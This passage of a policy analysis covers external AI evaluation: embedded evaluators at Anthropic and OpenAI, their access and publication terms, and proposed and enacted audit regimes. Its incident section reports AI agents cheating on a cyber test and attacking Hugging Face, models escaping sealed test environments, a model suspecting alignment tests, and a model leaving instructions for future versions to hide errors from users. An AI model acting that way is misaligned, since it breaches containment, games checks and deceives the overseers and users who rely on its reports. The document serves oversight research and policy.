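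Much depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets "reasonable efforts". A company that offers four days and limited access has not made a reasonable effort to find an evaluator for a 20-day test. Companies know roughly when they will finish a model, so the office could expect them to book evaluators months ahead and move the test by a few weeks if several launches coincide. It could also keep a few specialists available for models that nobody else can test.

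If a company still cannot find outside testers, it should have to provide stronger evidence that its model is safe. The Code already requires a safety margin that accounts for weaknesses in testing. In Bova and colleagues' detection model, halving the sensitivity of tests doubles the average underestimate of danger. A company that cannot find the outside testers it relied on for half of its testing sensitivity should therefore roughly double the part of its margin that covers missed abilities.

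## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators who test a model under the European Code come from outside the company. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies, in some cases for months, on models still in training or used only by staff. People in the field call them embedded evaluators. Their contracts determine how much they can see and publish, and the two companies' terms differ substantially.

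### Testing by invitation

Before that, outsiders mostly came in to do a particular job on a particular model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three reasons developers invite them. Outsiders can confirm the developer's own results by repeating its tests or checking its methods and reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. The developer decides when to bring them in and how thorough their work should be. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from a danger threshold, and that developers might add independent methods as a model gets closer.

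Reviewing a developer's test can take outsiders much less work than repeating it. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI gave the model extra training in dangerous skills to estimate what an attacker could achieve with it. Few outsiders had the computers or expertise to repeat the experiment. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company instead asked outsiders to review its methods and results. It changed the experiment in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations.

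OpenAI also says that its evaluators sign confidentiality agreements and that it checks their reports for accuracy and secrets before approving publication. It says it offers every evaluator money or free use of its models, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. In one contract excerpt, everything an evaluator discovers by using an unreleased model counts as confidential, so an evaluator who found a danger in a model that OpenAI then kept for internal use would need the company's permission to publish the finding. That condition still applied in June 2026, when METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol.

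OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises evaluators to state which claim a test supports, how they set it up, how much computing they used and how they checked for distortions. Its examples show how much these details can affect results. METR first calculated a time horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, then cut it to about 6 after discounting runs in which the model had cheated. When the UK institute allowed ten times as many tokens in simulated cyberattacks, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the highest token budget.

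Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52 percent of samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developer intended. Its correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave when it didn't suspect a test. OpenAI left open how outsiders should test for misalignment in general, and six months later this became the main subject of its embedded evaluations.

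### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) cites a TechCrunch count showing that news of agents exceeding their instructions came out about every two weeks from late August. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

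The attack on Hugging Face happened during a developer's own testing, so an evaluator who came in for the last two weeks before a launch would have arrived too late to prevent it. Hobbhahn and METR had already made this criticism of testing only before release. Many researchers, including some at Apollo, believe that outsiders stationed inside OpenAI could have averted the attack, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

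That may be too optimistic. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the attack and spent six days on site in all. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or incomplete, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, admitted he lacked good ways to understand what many agents working together are doing. A resident evaluator would have faced the same difficulty without knowing there was an attack to look for. Residents might have helped more before the attack, by asking how well the test environment was sealed.

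The argument for access to training depends less on the attack. A model that recognises tests can behave well in them and differently afterwards, so Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. Training records can also help. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone who only questioned the finished model could easily have missed this.

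Evaluators can also use training records to detect whether a developer trained its model to do well on a particular test. John Steidley of Palisade Research gives the example of testing whether a model resists being shut down. An evaluator without access to the training data cannot tell whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test.

The incidents also reduced testing capacity. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations. ITPro traced "misconfigurations" behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to Irregular, one of the outside testing companies. The halt was reasonable, because a cyber test that leaks can cause the damage it is supposed to measure. But during the halt, fewer outsiders were testing Anthropic's models for a danger that the incidents had just made more concrete. Moving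 evaluators inside the company doesn't remove the risk of leaks, since developers can also fail to contain their own tests.

### Two pledges and an accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same, with "employee-like access".

On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, NPR reported. The Accord is voluntary and, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), left open who would pay the evaluators, what they would see and to whom they would report.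 A company could plausibly keep the pledge on outside evaluation by hiring one auditor to read its safety documents, which is much less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

Negotiations over the details were difficult. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Evaluators often need the information that a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, to judge the risk.

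### Two researchers for three weeks

OpenAI had already tried a small version of the idea. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at the company, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the internal systems that monitor and restrict OpenAI's agents.

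OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to Reuters. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim, as it did with GPT-5.5's safeguards.

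The pilot is still good evidence that a little deep access can be productive. Two people had at most 32 working days between them, not counting weekends or any time they spent writing afterwards, and they found flaws in the company's monitoring that questioning a finished model could hardly have revealed.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

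Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it considers them justified as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. The day before, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits. Someone familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in them.

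METR is the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may publicly dispute |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, on the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has the most relevant expertise on biological weapons of any outside evaluator, but for now it needs Anthropic's permission to report what it finds. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

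According to Infobae, Anthropic has set four conditions for evaluators of leading models: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. First-tier evaluators do not meet the publishing condition. Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is also to evaluate Anthropic's models, is an awkward fit with the independence condition because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025 and Anthropic will pay directly for its evaluation work. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess.

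### Four evaluators at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It gave each a separate task, and their access depends on the task:

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four agreed claims; approved staff only; four months |
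| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run; a broader second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet settled |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Examine models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Mainly for the use of OpenAI's researchers |

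Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI to examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions and whether demanding tests bring out this behaviour. They will also look for attempts at subversion during OpenAI's internal use of the models, and judge whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind those attempts. They can see relevant code, training data and records, and can query checkpoints of models in training. OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

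Apollo will publish two reports, and may explain how redactions limit its conclusions. It also agreed to publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose that. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company delay or block an accurate account that Apollo cannot prove another way.

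In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, Transluce is confirming OpenAI's work, and Apollo and METR are applying their own methods. Goodfire is closer to extra staff, although it will also publish some findings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, compares Goodfire's role to contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

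None of the four is assigned to test whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI says its first embedded assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Outside tests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks still depend on the older kind of invitation and on the government institutes.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and he considers the four organisations credible, but he concluded that they fell well short of "employee-like access". The agreements are short pilots, evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI restricts whom they can talk to. He added that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger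 pledge, and Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was retreating from that pledge.

Others made similar complaints. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that an investigation isn't independent if its subject has the final say on much of what the investigators examine.

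OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

Ahmad's answer is somewhat convincing for Transluce, which mainly needs OpenAI's tests, their results and somebody to explain them. It is less convincing for Apollo's claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If an agent did something strange and nobody filed a report, the most likely evidence is a message between two engineers or one engineer's memory of it. An evaluator who cannot read the messages and can approach only people on a list would have trouble finding out.

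On the promise itself, the critics are right. The table compares the pilot, METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | Pilot at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two, for three weeks | Six | Six, for four months |
| What they can see | Internal code and documentation | Roughly what the company's risk teams see, with three exceptions | Material relevant to four agreed claims |
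| Whom they can talk to | Some technical staff | Staff, as colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| What they can publish | A broad summary | Their own assessments, without a veto | Two reports |
| Redactions | Evaluators could not disclose them | METR can dispute them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo can say more in public than METR and Redwood could after the pilot, so OpenAI's terms have improved since the summer. Apollo called the agreement an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

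### The dismissals

A month before it announced the four agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated the company's rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

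Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that the company would cut corners on safety as a result. OpenAI disputed his description and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that Altman's promise had been an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly.

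Both accounts of the dismissals could be true, because an employee might regard a message to an evaluator as ordinary cooperation while the company regards it as a breach. Either way, the effect is bad for evaluators, because anyone at OpenAI who is thinking of telling Apollo about a problem knows that three colleagues were dismissed. A clear written rule would help. Anthropic's staff, for example, can assume that they may tell METR's team anything they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, except information in three categories.

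### Can six people cover a laboratory?

Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners who work from decades of experience. Six people with employee-level access would also have as much to read as an employee does, and would spend much of their time keeping up with it.

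A simple calculation shows where Krell is right. Suppose a company's records contain five serious problems, scattered at random, and the evaluators have time to read a tenth of the records. They have a 41 percent chance of finding at least one problem and almost no chance of finding all five. If they read a fifth, the chance of finding at least one rises to 67 percent. A small team can do useful work, but if it reports no problems in an area, that may only be because it didn't examine that area. Evaluators should therefore list what they did not examine. Apollo's reports are to include questions it could not assess.

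Evaluators do much better than chance if somebody tells them where to look. Von Arx said employees can do this in interviews by helping outsiders find their blind spots. Restricting conversations with staff therefore harms a team of six more than a team of sixty, because the larger team could read more of the records itself.

Bank examiners also work for a regulator, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators. No law requires these arrangements, so the companies could end them early or decline to renew them. An evaluator that wants a second contract therefore has a reason to soften its first report. Publication rights limit this pressure, because METR could tell the public if Anthropic shut it out. But publishing wouldn't restore the lost access, and four months of access to OpenAI in 2026 wouldn't show what the models OpenAI trains in 2027 can do.

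In September 2026, the writer SE Gyges raised a different objection, that evaluators have social ties to the staff they are supposed to check. Some ties are hard to avoid because AI companies and evaluators recruit from the same small group of specialists, and months in the same office will create more. Evaluators could weaken these ties by rotating the people they send, as bank supervisors do, but each newcomer would have to learn how the company works. The whole field has only a few hundred people, so evaluators can't rotate them often.

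The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, whose author wants to prevent human extinction by superintelligent AI, goes further and argues that evaluation has become the AI safety community's flagship project and has ended up helping the companies. Embedding evaluators could add to this, since a company can advertise their presence whatever they find. But METR has already used its access to disagree publicly with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold, and a company that wanted only publicity would have little reason to allow that.

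### What depth costs

Embedding evaluators eases the shortages of time and access. A team already inside a company does not have to wait for an invitation or finish before a launch. It can also follow successive models without starting negotiations over each time. But embedding ties up more experienced people.

Testing a flagship for all four dangers in the Code takes 240 person-days, according to the earlier estimate for the European rules. Six people working full-time for a year provide about 1,320 person-days, enough to test the flagships of five companies. Apollo's four months at OpenAI come to about 500 person-days, enough to test two. The comparison is rough because the people METR and Apollo have sent could not do the part of the testing that requires a virologist.

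Whether depth is worth this depends on how well ordinary tests detect the danger. Suppose six people can either work inside one company, where they would detect a dangerous model 80 percent of the time, or run ordinary tests at five companies, including that one. Let a be the share of dangerous models that ordinary tests detect. If the chosen company has a dangerous model with probability p, and each of the other four with probability q, embedding detects more on average when

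p / q > 4a / (0.8 − a)

| Ordinary tests detect | Embedding is better if the chosen company's chance of having a dangerous model, compared with each of the others', is more than |
|---|---|
| 10% of dangerous models | 0.6 times as high |
| 30% | 2.4 times as high |
| 60% | 12 times as high |

The numbers are invented. Evaluators should embed at one company, even one no more suspect than the rest, if ordinary tests rarely detect the danger, but they should nearly always spread out across companies if those tests work fairly well.

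A model that hides its aims, or misbehaves only in internal use, belongs near the top of the table. Knowledge of how to make a virus probably belongs nearer the bottom, because evaluators can question a version of the model that doesn't refuse and compare its answers with an expert's. The mix of evaluators embedded at OpenAI fits this reasoning, since all four work on alignment and safeguards. The same reasoning suggests that SecureBio needs to work inside Anthropic less than it needs more time, the right version of the model and freedom to publish.

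The choice of companies is harder to defend, because evaluators went where developers let them in. Six companies signed the Accord, and the teams from METR and Apollo are at two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic. These two may well have the most dangerous internal models, and both have had serious incidents. METR also studied internal models at Google and Meta, in less depth, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But a developer that never invites evaluators gets no embedded team, however likely it is to have a dangerous model.

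METR is working at both companies. If it sent another six people to OpenAI, about a third of its staff, by the earlier press count, would be working inside the two companies. Unless METR can recruit replacements, it will have fewer people to run time-horizon tests on other developers' models.

Apollo Research answers part of this by arguing that outside evaluators can build expertise in detecting scheming and use it at several developers, none of which has much commercial reason to develop it alone. An evaluator could examine sensitive training records and publish only its conclusion, which would make a developer's claim more credible without revealing its secrets. Apollo acknowledges that this works only if such reviews become normal across the industry. With only one cooperative developer, the evaluator would still have to build all the expertise but could not use it anywhere else.

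Confidentiality rules can prevent that sharing even when several developers take part. At Anthropic, METR's six evaluators are walled off from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with them on other projects. The wall protects Anthropic's secrets, and METR needs it to work for competing companies at once. But if it also stops the six from sharing the methods they develop, METR's team at OpenAI will have to reinvent them. Contracts could allow embedded evaluators to take general methods with them, such as how to search training records for signs of deception, but not the records themselves.

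## Private auditors under public rules: a proposal and the first state laws

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own embedded evaluators and can end the arrangements. In January 2026, months before either company made its pledge, Brundage and colleagues proposed a more permanent system in which private auditors would regularly examine every leading AI company, and governments would set standards for the auditors and punish bad work. American states have since enacted parts of this proposal. California will officially recognise qualified auditors but does not require developers to hire one, and Illinois will require audits from 2028.

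### Auditing a company instead of testing a model

A test measures what a model can do. An audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, checks whether a company's claims about safety and security are true and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. It covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, that go well beyond dangerous capabilities.

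A sound test of one model can still give a wrong picture of the company. Suppose a developer sells a chatbot whose safeguards hold up well in tests. The company may also run an internal version that has fewer restrictions and can change the company's own code. Or the developer may loosen a filter a week after the test, so that customers use a different system from the one tested. A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may carry it out in small steps when it works as part of an agent. A thief who copies the model's parameters can run it without any of the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one part of it.

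Auditors would examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, including who approves a release and whether staff feel free to object. Hardware matters because training a large model takes a great deal of it. If a company ran 100,000 chips for a year and could not account for 5 percent of their time, the gap would be about 44 million chip-hours. At 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible working speed for a modern AI chip, that is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, or six times the amount of training at which the European rules presume a model to be highly capable. An auditor who compared the company's computing records with its list of models would know to ask about the gap, which testing the finished product would not reveal.

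Auditors therefore spend less effort running tests and more reading decision records, interviewing staff and repeating a sample of the company's own tests. This makes better use of scarce specialists. Auditors need a virologist to judge whether a company's biology tests are good, but not to check whether the company ran them on the final model and waited for the results before releasing it.

Audits still depend on good tests. If a company's tests cannot detect a dangerous ability, an auditor may correctly report that the company ran them all as planned, and the ability will still go undetected. Audits are best at catching carelessness and broken promises, and help less with the scientific problem of measuring what a model can do.

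### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. (The access levels AL1 to AL3 in the debate on the European rules describe only what evaluators get to see and how long they have.)

| Level | Length | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning, some internal information, interviews with key staff | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000 to $600,000 |
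| AAL-2, moderate | Months | A partial view of the workings of key systems, records of computing use and decisions, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, internal messages on safety, automated monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
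| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest step is between the second and third levels. At the first two, auditors look for mistakes and assume that the company is not trying to deceive them. At the third, they can catch most concealment, and at the fourth, they should catch even determined, well-funded deception. Brundage and colleagues intend the fourth level for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

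They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. They count METR's review of Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk among the earliest AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if heavy investment began soon. The date for AAL-3 now looks optimistic. AAL-3 would give auditors access to everything, but METR's team inside Anthropic, which has the deepest access of any outside evaluator at a leading developer, cannot see details of the models' architecture.

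In practice, auditors would tell a company about problems and let it fix them before publishing their report. This makes companies safer and more willing to cooperate, but most published audits will probably be favourable as a result. Readers could learn more about a company's habits if the report also listed the problems it had fixed during the audit.

### How often auditors would return

The proposal matches the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine security, safety culture and release procedures in depth once or twice a year. A large training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor things that can change overnight, such as how a model behaves for customers. Auditors would list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse if any of them no longer held.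 Nobody has settled how large a change should make a conclusion lapse. The threshold needs to be high enough that auditors don't waste time on trivial updates, but low enough that companies don't keep displaying outdated conclusions.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite an average of about two months between model releases at the leading developers. At that pace, an evaluator who tested one of a company's models a year would see about one release in six, while an auditor who examined how the company decides on releases would learn something about all six, as long as it followed the same procedure each time.

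### Finding enough auditors

The cost estimates, which Brundage and colleagues describe as very uncertain, suggest roughly how many people the scheme would need. If an auditor costs $250,000 a year, the figure guessed earlier for the American institute's staff, and nearly all the money goes on people, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would occupy about four people for a year. Auditing 15 companies at that level would occupy about 60 people, which the present field of a few hundred could probably manage. AAL-3 audits of the same companies, at $4 million each, would occupy about 240, perhaps most of the field.

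Even four people is probably too few to audit the largest developers. METR has six people at Anthropic, working mainly on one kind of risk. A full audit would also need specialists in biology, cyberattacks, computer security and company governance.

Brundage and colleagues don't expect one firm to employ all the specialists an audit needs. A lead auditor would take responsibility for the audit and hire subcontractors, including law firms, accountants and companies that test computer security by trying to break in. Subcontracting could quickly bring in people to audit governance and security, where professions already exist, but it would do little for the shortage of people who can test how much a model helps someone work with a biological virus. An accreditation programme with several grades and specialisms would show clients who is qualified for what. Legal protection for good-faith testing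 would make the work less risky.

Many people with the right skills have worked for AI companies and still own shares in them. Excluding them all would leave too few auditors, so the proposal bars only lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. Others on the team would have to disclose their shares. Someone who has just left an AI company could do a narrow technical job for an audit without a long cooling-off period.

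Kalkar and colleagues would add a professional certificate, renewed by periodic re-examination. They would also borrow a practice from forensic laboratories, some of which mix samples with known answers into ordinary casework so that analysts don't know when they are being tested. An overseer could similarly give AI auditors a model deliberately trained to hide a dangerous ability, and count how many auditors found it. This would also begin to supply the measurements of test sensitivity that Bova and colleagues called for.

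Auditors also need customers before they can hire staff. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of AI systems they buy for sensitive uses such as health and defence, and to clarify which AI risks insurers must cover. Insurers would then have a reason to offer better terms to audited companies.

### Why private auditors?

Governments could do this work themselves, and the UK institute already does some of it. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, both because most governments struggle to hire and keep experts and to keep up with the technology, and to avoid giving one institution too much power over AI. Under their proposal, governments would set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones, as they do in financial auditing.

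The American institute, with its small budget and rapid succession of directors, is an example of what they fear. The British one is a counterexample, since its technical staff alone is about three times the size of METR's entire staff at the last press count. Legal power matters at least as much as staff, because neither a private auditor nor the British institute can make a company open its records unless a law requires it.

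### California recognises auditors but requires no audits

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, deals with independent verification organisations, or IVOs, which are private auditors that the state has designated as experts in assessing AI risks. The text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for choosing them. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider their expertise, their conflicts of interest and their independence from the companies they assess. (Kalkar and colleagues describe 2028 as the deadline for auditors to obtain the designation, but in the statute it is the agency's deadline for writing the rules.)

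According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a companion bill that became law on the same day creates a public registry of AI auditors, who must register by 2029. Registration identifies auditors to the public but, unlike designation, does not mean that the state has judged their expertise.

SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an auditor. The audits it covers examine the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. For a large frontier developer, that law includes California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires it to publish and carry out a safety framework. An auditor could therefore check whether the developer follows its framework, but would not have to run new tests for dangerous capabilities.

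An audit gives a developer a little legal help. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of the system to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. The first version of the bill offered much more protection. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators dropped this presumption, which was the strongest reason for a developer to volunteer for an audit. But it would also have given developers a strong reason to look for an undemanding certifier, so the weaker version may produce fewer but more honest audits.

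Under SB 813, a developer that fails an audit faces no automatic penalty, because failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. The agency must, however, set up procedures for suspending or removing designated auditors, and it must consider false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

The final law is also narrower than some drafts. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version that would have created a state commission and a second kind of audit, to assess systems against an "advanced safety standard". The final law includes neither. The second kind of audit would have given auditors an official reason to look for dangers that no state law yet covers.

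The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary and flexible in a press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. It also says the law carries out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel on AI, that independent third parties should evaluate AI systems. The law does this only partly, because it should help buyers, insurers and courts tell a serious evaluator from a poor one, but no evaluation will take place unless a developer wants it.

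### Illinois, Connecticut and Congress

Other legislatures have made different choices. The table relies on the survey of American laws by Kalkar and colleagues, which runs to October 2026.

| | California SB 813 | Connecticut HB 5222 | Illinois SB 315 | Federal FRONTIER AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Law | Law | Bill, introduced in July 2026 |
| Does anyone have to undergo an audit? | No | No | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Very large frontier developers, every six months |
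| Who approves auditors | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five in a pilot | No authority specified | Department of Commerce |
| What auditors check | Controls needed to comply with state law | AI systems, against risk standards set by the state | Catastrophic risks | Whether developers are reducing catastrophic risks |
| What the developer gains | Relevant evidence in court | Supporting evidence in civil cases | Compliance with its legal duty | Compliance with its legal duty |

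Illinois has gone furthest among the states, because it requires large frontier developers to be audited. But no one is responsible for approving the auditors, who only have to be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. A developer will presumably be the first to judge whether its auditor meets those conditions. It could help if Illinois accepted only auditors that California had designated, since California's law provides for designating auditors but does not require developers to use them.

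Illinois requires an audit but does not require a passing result. A bad result could still have consequences if the public, customers or a court learned of it. The effect of an audit therefore depends largely on what auditors may publish, and the same is true of evaluations by the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

The FRONTIER AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties in the House of Representatives, would require audits by licensed auditors and have the American testing institute write evaluation standards. The institute would be a weak foundation for this system at present, after its turmoil in 2026.

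A separate discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have the institute itself license auditors to examine frontier models twice a year. It would also override some state AI laws and protect auditors from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That protection might make auditors more willing to take on risky work, but nobody could sue them for carelessness. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for auditors, but only for those who follow established good practice, which would keep some pressure on them to be careful.

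### Do revenue limits lead auditors to the riskiest developers?

Illinois and the federal bill both single out large developers. California's 2025 transparency law defined "large" as having annual revenue of more than $500 million. Officials can check revenue from a company's accounts, and a revenue threshold spares small firms. But the danger depends on what a company's models can do, which is why Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by capability. A general-purpose model counts as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. As an illustration, they suggest AAL-2 audits for companies that have come within three months of the best in the past year.

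If time horizons double every four months, a model a year behind has an eighth of the leader's time horizon, and one three months behind has about 60 percent of it. The table compares the two rules for four invented developers.

| Developer | Annual revenue | How far its best model is behind the leader | Included under a $500 million limit | Included under the capability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
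| Market leader | $40 billion | Level | Yes | Yes, at AAL-2 |
| Large consumer company | $2 billion | 10 months | Yes | Yes, at AAL-1 |
| Research company that sells nothing | None | 2 months | No | Yes, at AAL-2 |
| Open-weight developer | $200 million | 6 months | No | No |

A revenue threshold probably covers most of the riskiest developers today, because few companies can afford to train a leading model without large sales. Its most serious gap is a well-funded company with little revenue that keeps its best model for its own research. Even if that model earned nothing, it could help automate AI research or escape the company's control.

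Neither rule covers the open-weight developer. Brundage and colleagues leave open-weight models out because their framework is largely about getting access to secrets, which is less of a problem when anyone can download the model. But downloading a model does not show an auditor how its developer tested it or decided to release it. An audit of that decision, like deep tests of open-weight models, would be most useful before release.

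Supporters of a revenue limit can point out that audits take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. An AAL-1 audit costs at most about 0.1 percent of a year's revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 6 to 12 percent for one earning $5 million. A small company's model can still be dangerous, however, so legislators could use capability to decide who needs an audit and revenue to decide how much each company pays. Kalkar and colleagues propose fees on a sliding scale.

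The capability rule is also hard to apply, because someone has to measure a model before deciding whether to audit its developer, and a company may not disclose what its internal models can do. Officials could avoid this problem by requiring audits of any developer that exceeds either a revenue threshold or a training-compute threshold. The research company in the table would exceed the compute threshold.

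### Could the industry capture its auditors?

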